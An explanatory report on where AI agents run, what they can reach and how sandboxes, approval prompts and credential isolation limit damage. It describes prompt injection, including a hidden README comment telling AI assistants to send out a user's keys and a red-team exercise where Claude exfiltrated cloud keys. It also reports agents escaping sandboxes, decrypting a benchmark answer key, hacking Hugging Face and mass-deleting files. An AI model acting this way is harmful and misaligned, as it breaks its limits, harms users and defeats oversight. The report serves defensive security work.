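# Where an AI agent runs, what it can reach there, and how much damage it can do

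## The parts of an AI agent and where each can run

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool might be a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor, a web browser or a connection to a company's database. After each call, the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text for a person to act on, an agent can act directly. So when an agent goes wrong, the damage depends heavily on which machine it was working on and which accounts it could use from there.

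People disagree about how much access to give agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other government agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. But according to *How we contain Claude across products*, developers at Anthropic, a large AI company, now routinely give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service. A year earlier, the company would have rejected that much access outright.

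### One tool call from start to finish

The program that runs the loop is called the harness. It is separate from the model, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic gives them different names in its own coding agent, where Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code is Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step what Codex does on a programmer's own machine.

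Suppose the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness builds a prompt from the tool descriptions, the current permissions and folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model over the network. The model responds with a request to use the "shell" tool in that folder to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

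At this point the model has only produced structured text, and nothing has happened on the computer. The harness has to decide what to do with that text. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a mature harness puts the proposed action into a fixed format, checks it against the current permissions, and rejects it or has it revised if it fails. Some harnesses also ask the user for approval before going ahead.

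If the request passes, the harness starts the command in the execution environment, which here is the laptop. The command prints the file. The harness collects the output, appends it to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a closing message to the user, which ends the turn.

The model never touches the computer directly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may use. Developers often write safety rules into an agent's instructions in plain English, but those rules only influence what the model produces next, and later text in the conversation can override them. A restriction built into the harness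 or the operating system holds whatever the model produces, provided somebody built it correctly.

A sandbox, meaning an execution environment with enforced limits on files, network or system calls, may also cover less than a user assumes. Bolin points out that the sandbox that comes with Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Many users add tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard. Codex does not sandbox those tools, so each one has to enforce its own restrictions.

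### Five parts in different places

An AI agent's model, harness, execution environment, credentials and session log can each be in a different place.

The model usually runs in a vendor's data centre, even when people call the agent "local". Anthropic's *Data usage* states that Claude Code runs on the user's machine but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Since the harness puts each tool's output into the next prompt, the contents of any file the agent reads are sent too. This remains true when a sandbox blocks network access for the agent's commands, as long as the harness runs outside the sandbox and keeps its own connection to the model. Codex users, however, can connect the harness to any server with a compatible interface, which could in principle be in their own building.

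The harness and the execution environment often share a machine, but they don't have to, and vendors increasingly pull them apart.

Credentials are the keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that let their holder act on a service. They need separate treatment because someone who steals one can use it without the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. (A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network.) An attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing weaker tokens, but it would have had to assume limits on what Claude could do with them, even as the model became more capable. Instead, it moved the tokens to a place that code in the sandbox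 could not access.

The log records the messages, the tool calls and their results, so it holds a copy of much of what the agent has read. Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data can turn up in intermediate messages that the user never sees. Claude Code keeps its transcripts as plain text in the user's home folder for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's standard is to retain commercial customers' data on its side for 30 days as well. With OpenAI's hosted agent service, the log stays with OpenAI even if the commands run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Agents API* warns that a customer who supplies the sandbox still cannot get zero data retention. A company that moves its files and commands in-house for confidentiality therefore still leaves a record of the session outside.

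### Three arrangements, and mixtures of them

Most products start from one of three arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, the harness and the commands both run on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can run any command the user could, subject to permissions.

In a cloud session, the vendor creates a sandbox for one task, usually with a copy of the project inside, and the user's computer provides only the interface.

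The third arrangement is for companies that build agents into their own products. They can use a framework, a library that runs the loop inside the company's application, such as the Agents SDK described in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*. Or they can rent a managed platform, where the vendor runs the loop and provides the supporting systems.

Anthropic sells a version of each, so its products make for a fairly clean comparison:

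| Part | Claude Code on a laptop | Claude Code on the web | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor's data centre | Vendor's data centre | Vendor's data centre |
| Harness | User's computer | Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic's cloud |
| Execution environment | User's computer | Virtual machine at Anthropic with a copy of the project | Container at Anthropic, or a sandbox the customer controls |
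| Credentials | Usually on the user's computer | GitHub login stays outside the sandbox, behind a proxy | Logins for connected tools sit in a vault outside the sandbox |
| Log | User's disk, usually with a copy at the vendor | Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic's cloud |

The last column already contains a mixture of locations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced an option to keep the loop on Anthropic's servers while the tools run on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI made a similar split in the hosted service it released in September 2026 (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI always runs the harness, but the customer chooses the execution environment. OpenAI's *Architecture* lists a remote sandbox, a Docker container, a function on Amazon's cloud and "your laptop" among the options, as well as no environment at all.

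Desktop products also run different parts in different environments. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its loop directly on the user's computer but executes code in a virtual machine on the same computer. The virtual machine has its own kernel and can access only the folders the user has shared. Local MCP servers run outside it. To judge how exposed they are, users need to know where each of the five parts runs, not just whether a product is called "local" or "cloud".

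### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts security risks by where they start. The first source is user misuse, where a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. This can be as ordinary as asking the agent to get around an annoying check, or running a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and has seen one work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

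Outside attackers reach the agent through files, tools or the network. Some attack the harness or a proxy as they would any other software. Others use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent will read and hoping it follows them as if they came from the user.

Suppose the README from earlier came from a stranger's project and contains a comment, invisible on the formatted page, instructing AI assistants to post the user's access keys to a certain web address before continuing. The agent runs `cat README.md` for a legitimate reason. The harness appends the output, including the comment, to the conversation, so the model's input now contains the attacker's instruction as well as the user's.

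A person would probably see that they shouldn't take orders from the file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model might not, because it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The agency therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem. Training models to resist these attacks helps a lot. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try. The figure was 5–6% after 100 tries that adapted to the model's responses, which is the more relevant measure when an attacker can easily retry.

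The three sources are useful categories, but real cases can involve more than one. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, as part of an internal exercise, tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker wrote the instruction, the user submitted it and the model carried it out, so the case could fit at least two of the three sources. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the request came from the user.

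It therefore makes sense to design the environment without guessing what might cause an agent to act harmfully. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, treats the agent itself as the adversary and calls it "immaterial to the threat model" whether the agent has read a malicious file or made a bad inference on its own.

### Blast radius

Blast radius is everything an agent could read, change, send out or destroy if it went wrong. One can work it out for a given setup by asking what the agent can read, what it can change, where it can send data, and what outlasts the task.

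Agents can often read more than their task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

How much damage a change can do depends largely on whether someone can undo it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to reverse. Those snapshots can't restore a remote database or undo a deployment.

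Where an agent can send data matters most when considered with what it can read. An agent that reads a secret key does little harm until it can send the key elsewhere, but with an open network connection it may do so within seconds. The agent's connection to the model also counts, since the model's vendor receives whatever the agent reads.

The last question is the easiest to overlook because it concerns a time when the agent seems to have finished. Coding agents keep notes between sessions. Claude Code, for example, loads a project instruction file and part of its saved memory every time it starts. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in one of those files will come back in each new session. A stolen credential also keeps working after the task ends, until somebody revokes it.

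Prasakis describes two boundaries around a sandbox. The south boundary lies between the sandbox and the host, which is the computer it runs on. It is meant to stop the agent from installing malware on the host or deleting files there that the user never shared. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine, including those on the internet. It keeps data inside the sandbox from leaking and protects the rest of the world from the agent. As an example of the danger to others, Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and the local network, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

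A strong south boundary does not secure the north one. An agent sealed inside a virtual machine can still upload every file in it if the network is open. Even with both boundaries in place, a sandbox would not catch an agent ruining the project folder it is supposed to work on or misusing a service it has permission to use.

### Supervising an agent and limiting it

Anthropic distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. Under supervision, a person or a second model looks at the agent's actions and stops the bad ones. Limits, such as sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic, are set in advance and apply whether or not anyone is watching.

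Supervision can take context into account, but it misses things, partly because people tire of approval prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through roughly 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. A limit that works as designed has no comparable miss rate. If a key never enters the sandbox, no prompt can extract it from there. In the exercise with the Amazon keys, Anthropic concluded that only limits would have worked, either blocking the outgoing request or keeping the key file out of the agent's reach.

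Limiting what an agent can reach also makes it less useful. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do very little damage but also can't touch the user's own files. Limits are also imprecise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write to company devices because patching seems to require it. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and no limit stops it because the permission that allowed the patch also allowed the deletion. Narrower write access would have prevented this, as would a supervisor who read the request and wondered why a patch involved the logs.

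## What an agent can reach on a user's own computer

Desktop operating systems inherited their basic security model from shared machines, where the main worry was one person reading or deleting another's files. So Windows, macOS and Linux attach rights to user accounts. When someone logs in and opens a terminal, the system labels the terminal with that person's account. Every program started from the terminal, directly or through another program, gets the same label. When one of these programs tries to open a file, the system mostly checks whether the account may open it, regardless of which program made the request or why.

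When an agent runs on a laptop, the user starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell runs `cat README.md`. All of these processes run as the user, so the operating system lets them read any file the user can read. It would also allow `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which prints a private key for logging in to remote servers.

By contrast, apps on Android and iOS phones declare the permissions they want, and the user has to grant them before an app can use certain data or features, as Pirch and colleagues point out. macOS does some of this by requiring the user's permission before an application first opens the Desktop or Documents folder. But the permission applies to the terminal application, so a programmer who granted it years ago has in effect granted it to any agent that runs there. An ordinary account still can't replace system files or open other people's private folders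 without an administrator's password. That offers only modest protection to someone who is the only user of their laptop, since nearly everything they would mind losing is in their own account.

Other programs, such as text editors, have the same rights as an agent. Anthropic notes that several times a week developers already run `npm install`, which downloads code from untrusted sources and can execute it. But an agent chooses its commands as it runs, partly based on text that strangers may have written, while an ordinary program does roughly what its author wrote.

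### From personal files to the office network

Without a sandbox, an agent can read and change the user's documents, photos and other projects as easily as the project it is working on. This includes folders that sync to a cloud drive, where a deletion may spread to the user's other devices.

Keys can be a bigger problem than documents, because an agent that has one can do damage far from the laptop, up to deleting a company's production database. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people host on their own machines, has an optional sandbox and a list of folders that nobody may share with it. The list, in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, is a decent inventory of the secrets in a programmer's home folder. It includes `.ssh` for server logins, `.aws` for Amazon's cloud, `.gnupg` for encryption keys, and `.netrc` for passwords to network services. Many of these files are plain text.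 A passphrase on an SSH key gives limited protection, because programmers often load the unlocked key into a background program, and any command running as the user can then use that program to log in with the key.

Environment variables are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep access keys in them for convenience, and the agent's shell inherits all of them. The agent can expose a key by accident. If it prints its environment variables to work out why a build failed, any keys among them enter the conversation and are sent to the model's vendor.

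Browsers hold another kind of credential, the cookie that a website sets after a login to prove who the user is, often for weeks. Some browsers encrypt these cookies on disk, so copying the file may not work, but an agent that controls the browser can use them without copying them. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, a model that uses a browser profile with logged-in sessions can access those accounts and their data. OpenClaw therefore gives the agent a separate profile by default.

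An agent can also reach services on localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. Developers run test databases and administration pages there, often without a password. They assume that only their own programs can connect, but the agent is one of those programs. Docker, a popular tool for running containers, also accepts commands locally. On many Linux machines, any program that can send Docker commands can use it to open the entire disk with administrator's rights, which bypasses the one protection that the user's account still offered.

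Finally, the laptop is usually on a network with other machines. At home, that means the router's settings page, a backup drive, and perhaps a partner's computer. In an office or over a company VPN, it can mean internal wikis and servers that accept requests from any machine on the internal network. An agent on an employee's laptop is already inside the network that an outside attacker would have to break into.

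### What coding agents do by default

How much of this a coding agent can actually use depends on the product. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded, among much else, how each one isolates the commands it runs:

| How the agent runs commands | Agents |
|---|---|
| In the user's own shell, with no isolation | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
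| In a fresh shell for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| In the user's shell, with a checkpoint after each tool call | Cline |
| Under restrictions from the operating system | Codex CLI |
| In a Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| With file edits held in memory instead of on disk | Moatless Tools |
| The model never chooses commands to run | Agentless |

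Agents in the first three rows have much the same reach. A fresh shell still runs under the user's account, so it can open all the same files. Cline's checkpoints are stored in a separate copy of the project's history and are useful for undoing a bad edit, but they don't stop the agent from reading a key or sending it somewhere. So five of the 13 agents can reach everything in the user's account unless somebody rejects a particular action.

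The agents in containers are mostly a different sort of product. Several come from research on automatic bug fixing, where nobody watches the agent work, so their developers had to build safety into the environment. Rombaut finds no common approach to safety among interactive tools. Aider's developers rely on the user, who picks the files and reviews the changes. Gemini CLI checks each tool call against configurable rules that allow it, block it or send it to the user. OpenCode offers the user "Allow Once", "Always Allow" and "Reject". Cline lets users set approval separately for each tool and command pattern, and has a fully autonomous setting called "YOLO". Codex adds a second model that scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 80.

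Rombaut studied fixed versions of the code, and defaults change quickly. Claude Code isn't in the table because Anthropic distributes it without readable source code. The table lists Gemini CLI as having no isolation, yet Prasakis includes Google's agent among those with their own sandbox, alongside Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build. Both can be right if the sandbox is off by default, in which case it doesn't protect someone who installs the tool and starts working without switching it on.

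### Approval prompts

When nothing else limits an agent's access to the user's account, the first defence is usually an on-screen permission prompt. Claude Code launched with about the simplest version of this. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network.

There is a good case for asking the user to approve an agent's commands. Anthropic argues that the average Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands and knows that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. Such a user can often tell whether a deletion makes sense at that point in the project, which can't be determined by a fixed rule. With approval prompts, the user also doesn't have to start a virtual machine or install a second set of tools, and the agent keeps the access that makes it useful.

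The problem is that users see too many permission prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved roughly 93% of them, and within weeks the company noticed what it calls approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The 93% doesn't prove this by itself, because most of what a coding agent tries to do is harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly everything. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that people approve, which the overall approval rate doesn't show. Still, someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests in a row is more likely to miss a harmful one, and Anthropic considered the problem serious enough to redesign the product around it.

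Experience changes how people supervise agents, but it's less clear that it makes them safer. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking each step and now step in when the agent goes wrong. That seems sensible, and it's how people tend to manage competent colleagues. However, users have to notice when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as models write longer and more ambitious commands, or when a person runs several agents at once. This approach also works only for damage that is slow or reversible.

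Approval prompts work even worse for people who aren't programmers. Anthropic's example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders below it. An office worker has no way to judge that command, and asking them to approve it mostly shifts the blame to them, so Anthropic didn't rely on command-by-command approval in Claude Cowork.

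One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. When Anthropic added operating-system restrictions to Claude Code so that commands inside them could run without approval, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. With fewer prompts, users may have time to read each one.

### Where a prompt comes too late or asks the wrong person

An approval prompt relies on the person at the keyboard to recognise an attack. In Anthropic's exercise with the Amazon keys, the attacker sent an employee the malicious prompt in an ordinary-looking email, along the lines of "can you run this for me?", and the employee pasted it in.

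Neither an approval prompt nor other kinds of supervision would have helped. The prompt would have gone to the employee, who had just agreed to run the script as a favour to a colleague. Claude Code's launch defaults let the agent read files without approval, so reading the key file would not even have triggered a prompt. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Only limits on file access or network traffic would have worked, because they don't depend on anyone's approval.

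When a user first opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers also reported three vulnerabilities that let an attacker act before that question appeared. In the most direct one, the harness read the project's settings during startup, and those settings could define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at certain moments. If a developer downloaded a stranger's project to review it and started Claude Code there, the stranger's command would run with all the developer's rights before the developer had agreed to anything.

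The model played no part in this, so better training would not have prevented it. The fault was in ordinary software design, and Anthropic fixed it by not reading or running project settings until the user has accepted the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading a configuration or listening on localhost with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. This goes against habit, because a file on one's own disk feels safe even if a stranger wrote it and it has only just arrived.

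### The deletion of 48,000 files

An agent's mistakes can affect as much of a user's computer as an attack can. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. This is the developer's own account, and the press reports all seem to rely on that post, which has since disappeared.

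InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) describes a developer using Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Claude Code had instructions to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of its 11 tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror", which contained 614 junctions. Junctions are Windows entries that look like folders but redirect to a folder elsewhere, and these led to the developer's working files.

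To delete the old mirror safely, a program has to remove each junction without touching the folder it points to. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French site Developpez.com, traces the error to a script the agent wrote. The script treated the junctions as real folders and deleted the contents of the folders they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files in all, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The agent then reported the damage to the developer in a message that included the words "I broke something".

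The project used Git, a program that records every version of a project's files, but the deletion also hit Git's own storage. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. A copy on another machine would have made the loss much less serious. The developer had asked for the right precaution, a separate copy to work on, but had no way of enforcing it. The copy contained links back to the original, and the agent had permission to follow them.

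Supervision probably wouldn't have saved the files. The script removed about 470 live files a second, so a user who took ten seconds to notice and react would already have lost about 4,700. A permission prompt beforehand would probably have shown a request to clean up a test folder, which is what the developer wanted. To see a reason to refuse, the developer would have had to read the script and remember how Windows handles junctions.

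Other reports describe even larger losses. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from the same month, describes a developer who was testing protections against such accidents. These stories show how much a single accident can destroy when the agent has rights to the whole account. A few press stories can't show how often such accidents happen, and some were bound to happen with so many people using these tools.

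### Assistants that run day and night

Coding agents usually work while their users are nearby, but some newer assistants run all the time. One of these is OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025. People install it on a computer they control, connect it to their email, calendar and messaging apps, and message it from their phones. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

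Pirch and colleagues describe the agent's central program as an endless loop that waits for events. An event can be a chat message, a signal from another web service, a scheduled job, or a "heartbeat", meaning a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to check for work. Each event starts the usual cycle of model and tool calls. So the agent may run a command at four in the morning because a timer went off, when nobody is there to approve or interrupt it.

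According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off unless the owner configures it, and shell commands run on the host computer without prompts. The developers describe the product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. These defaults are defensible on that assumption, because the owner may do anything on the machine, so an assistant acting for the owner may too. The assumption holds up less well when the agent receives text from other people.

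OpenClaw has some controls on who can talk to it. On a regular installation, its gateway, which receives messages, accepts connections only from the same computer. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that on most chat services, an unknown person who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and that the agent responds in group chats only if they are on an allowlist. However, the ready-made container images open the gateway to the network, so an owner who picks a container for safety also has to set up authentication. A few workplace chat services let in every member of the workspace.

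These checks apply to senders, and a trusted sender can pass on untrusted text. If the owner asks for a summary of today's email, the agent reads whatever strangers have sent. Anthropic's staff faced a similar risk after the exercise with the cloud keys. They had posted the working prompt in their internal Slack before someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

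An assistant that receives messages all day also has more ways to act on a malicious one. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can write to conversations other than the one the request came from, including on other services. It can also create scheduled jobs that continue after the chat ends, so an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenClaw advises owners to deny any agent that handles untrusted content the tools for scheduling jobs and for starting or messaging other agent sessions. This seems to include assistants that read their owner's email, so the advice covers a large part of what people install OpenClaw for.

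The browser involves the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness. The separate profile protects the user's accounts, but it also prevents the agent from using them for tasks such as booking a train ticket. So OpenClaw can also connect to the user's own signed-in Chrome, in one of two ways. The first shows a permission prompt on first use, which someone must be at the computer to answer. The second uses a browser extension and needs nobody at the computer, and the documentation recommends it for owners who are away and want to use their existing logins.

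Users also extend OpenClaw with third-party skills, which are written instructions that may come with programs, and plugins, which run inside the gateway and so share its access to the owner's credentials. Pirch and colleagues report that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw and three similar assistants, each in a virtual machine that they reset between attempts. They used the recommended default settings where possible, and sent the attacks through chat messages or a malicious skill. All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw. Only seven worked on IronClaw, a rewrite whose main aim is security, partly because it lacks some of the features the attacks rely on. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container, stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets, but did little against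 attacks that stayed within the agent's conversations and memory.

The score against OpenClaw is harsher than it looks, because in some of the attacks one user of the assistant stole from another. OpenClaw's developers explicitly don't promise to keep hostile users apart, and they tell owners who need that to run separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally under separate accounts or on separate computers. Pirch and colleagues also count an agent's ability to message arbitrary people as a failure, while OpenClaw's developers present messaging across services as a feature. But other attacks, such as harvesting credentials or rewriting the agent's own code, would harm a sole owner just as much.

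Giving the agent a separate account is useful even if only one person uses the assistant. Permissions are set per account, so an agent with its own account can't open the owner's private files unless the owner has shared them. It can still reach the network and any service it has a login for. OpenClaw's optional sandbox restricts the agent further. By default, its container has no network connection, a read-only system, and no access to the agent's regular workspace.

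### How many people use a sandbox

Most of these products now offer some way to restrict the agent. Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had done so in the past, and 35 (51.5%) never had.

The sample is small and not random. Prasakis recruited through his own professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech, where he was a student, and he treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, which suggests that sandboxes are rarer among programmers in general than in the sample. But the survey may also undercount sandboxes, because Codex restricts its commands by default, and some of the 26 respondents who used it may not have thought of that as a sandbox.

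Among respondents without a sandbox, 60% had never considered one, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The effort may be smaller than they imagine, since 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. The most common complaints from people with sandbox experience were about getting localhost and other network connections to work, setting up their tools and logins again, and moving files in and out. An unrestricted agent has much of this access by default, and whoever sets up a sandbox has to restore enough of it for the agent to do its job.

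## Operating-system sandboxes for local agents

The lightest way to restrict a local agent is to use security features that the operating system already has. The agent still works on the user's computer with the real project and tools, but its commands run with fewer rights than the user's account has. The user doesn't have to start a virtual machine or copy files in and out of it.

### A sandboxed command from start to finish

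Suppose an agent runs a project's tests with `npm test`, and one of the test scripts, which came from a stranger, tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc`. Without a sandbox, the script would succeed, and the line would run whenever the user opened a terminal.

Before running a command such as `npm test` in a sandbox, the harness writes a policy listing what the command may read, write and connect to. The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets a command write to the project folder and a temporary folder, read nearly the whole disk, and contact only approved websites. The harness then starts a small launcher program, which passes the policy to the kernel and runs the command under those restrictions.

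`npm` starts another program to run the tests, and that program starts the stranger's script. Each inherits the policy of the program that started it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same behaviour in Codex, where Git, package managers and test runners stay within the limits set for the original command.

Ordinary programs can't write to the disk by themselves, so to change `~/.bashrc` the script has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The user's account has permission to edit the file, but the policy doesn't allow it, so the kernel blocks the write and returns an error. On a Mac the error is typically "Operation not permitted", and on Linux it is "Read-only file system". The script probably crashes, and the harness sends the error message to the model like any other output.

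A permission prompt would have shown only `npm test`, which looks harmless. The kernel checks what the program actually tries to do, no matter how many nested scripts led to the attempt.

### Seatbelt on macOS

On macOS, Seatbelt enforces these policies. According to the programming blog jmmv.dev (2019), it can control which file paths, network addresses and ports a process may access, and which programs the process may start. A harness writes its rules into a profile and passes it to `sandbox-exec`, a command that comes with macOS, so the user has nothing to install.

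Apple discourages other companies from building custom sandboxes on macOS. By 2019, it had listed the `sandbox-exec` command as deprecated for at least two major versions of the system, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. In *Restricting child process sandbox*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer wrote that the company doesn't support custom sandboxes.

Makers of coding agents use Seatbelt anyway, because the alternatives suit them less. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also considered containers, virtual machines and App Sandbox, Apple's official system for apps in its store. App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, which is impractical when the agent may compile a new program and run it a minute later. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Chrome and Apple's own system applications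 also depend on Seatbelt. Apple is therefore unlikely to remove it soon, but has not promised to keep custom profiles working.

### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux spreads the same job over several tools, which harnesses combine.

Bubblewrap is a launcher that gives a command its own view of the file system. According to Bubblewrap's README, this view starts out empty. The harness then adds folders and marks each as writable or read-only. The command can't see any folder the harness leaves out. Bubblewrap can also give the command a separate network that contains only the command's own localhost. Claude Code uses this to cut commands off from the internet, then lets approved traffic out through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox.

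According to its README, Bubblewrap is not a ready-made sandbox, and the protection it provides depends entirely on the arguments it receives. Knowing that a product uses Bubblewrap is therefore not enough to judge how safe the product is. A harness could use Bubblewrap to let a command see only one folder, or to let it read and write the entire disk.

Landlock lets a running process use the kernel to restrict its own rights, without an administrator's permission. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the limits then apply to every process it starts, and any process can add limits but not remove them. This suits a launcher, which can restrict itself and then start the agent's command.

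Landlock's network rules apply to port numbers, so a rule could allow port 443, which most web traffic uses, but couldn't allow one website and block another. Older versions of Linux also support fewer kinds of rule, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever ones the kernel supports. That is sensible for adding some protection to an application on any machine, but an agent sandbox with the same policy could restrict less on an older kernel, unless the harness checks for missing support and stops.

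Seccomp filters system calls. A process gives the kernel a short program that checks each call's number and arguments, and can block the call or kill the process. The filter can't follow pointers, which are references to data elsewhere in memory. Programs pass file names as pointers, so seccomp can forbid a type of operation but can't distinguish `README.md` from a private key. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". The main purpose of filtering is to reduce the amount of kernel code that a hostile program can attack.

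Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The filter is important for Windows users who run Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows. WSL2 uses one of these sockets to launch Windows programs, so without the filter, a sandboxed Linux command can start a program on the Windows side.

### Why Windows needed a different design

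When David Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes three existing Windows features that the team rejected.

AppContainer is Windows' own sandbox for applications. It enforces its limits well, but it is designed for applications whose needs are known in advance. Codex's needs are hard to predict because it may call Git, Python, a package manager or a program its developers have never heard of.

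Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It provides stronger isolation and can run almost anything, but it doesn't contain the user's project and tools. It also isn't available on Windows Home, so many users can't run it.

The team also looked at integrity levels, which Windows uses to stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. Codex could have run at a low integrity level, with the project folder marked low so that Codex could write to it. But then every other low-integrity program on the computer could have written to the folder.

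So the team built its own sandbox. The first version used the access lists that Windows attaches to files, which record who may do what. Each user or group on those lists has a security identifier, or SID, and Windows lets programs create SIDs that belong to no real person. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to change files in the workspace. It then ran the agent's commands in a mode that allows a write only if the user has permission and at least one SID on a short list, which includes `sandbox-write`, does too. The agent could therefore change files in the workspace but normally not the user's photos, because no SID on the list had permission to change them.

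The short list also includes "Everyone", the Windows group for all users, so a command can still write to any folder that both the user and "Everyone" have permission to change.

This version didn't need an administrator's permission, but it couldn't use the Windows firewall. Instead, Codex set environment variables that pointed network traffic at a dead address, and put fake versions of the SSH tools where commands would find them first. This stopped ordinary tools, but a program that ignored the variables and opened its own connection could reach the internet directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says it was never meant to withstand hostile code.

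The firewall would have been hard to use even with permission. Its rules can match a real user or a particular program, but not an invented SID. A rule against the user would also have blocked the user's browser, and a rule against `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the computer.

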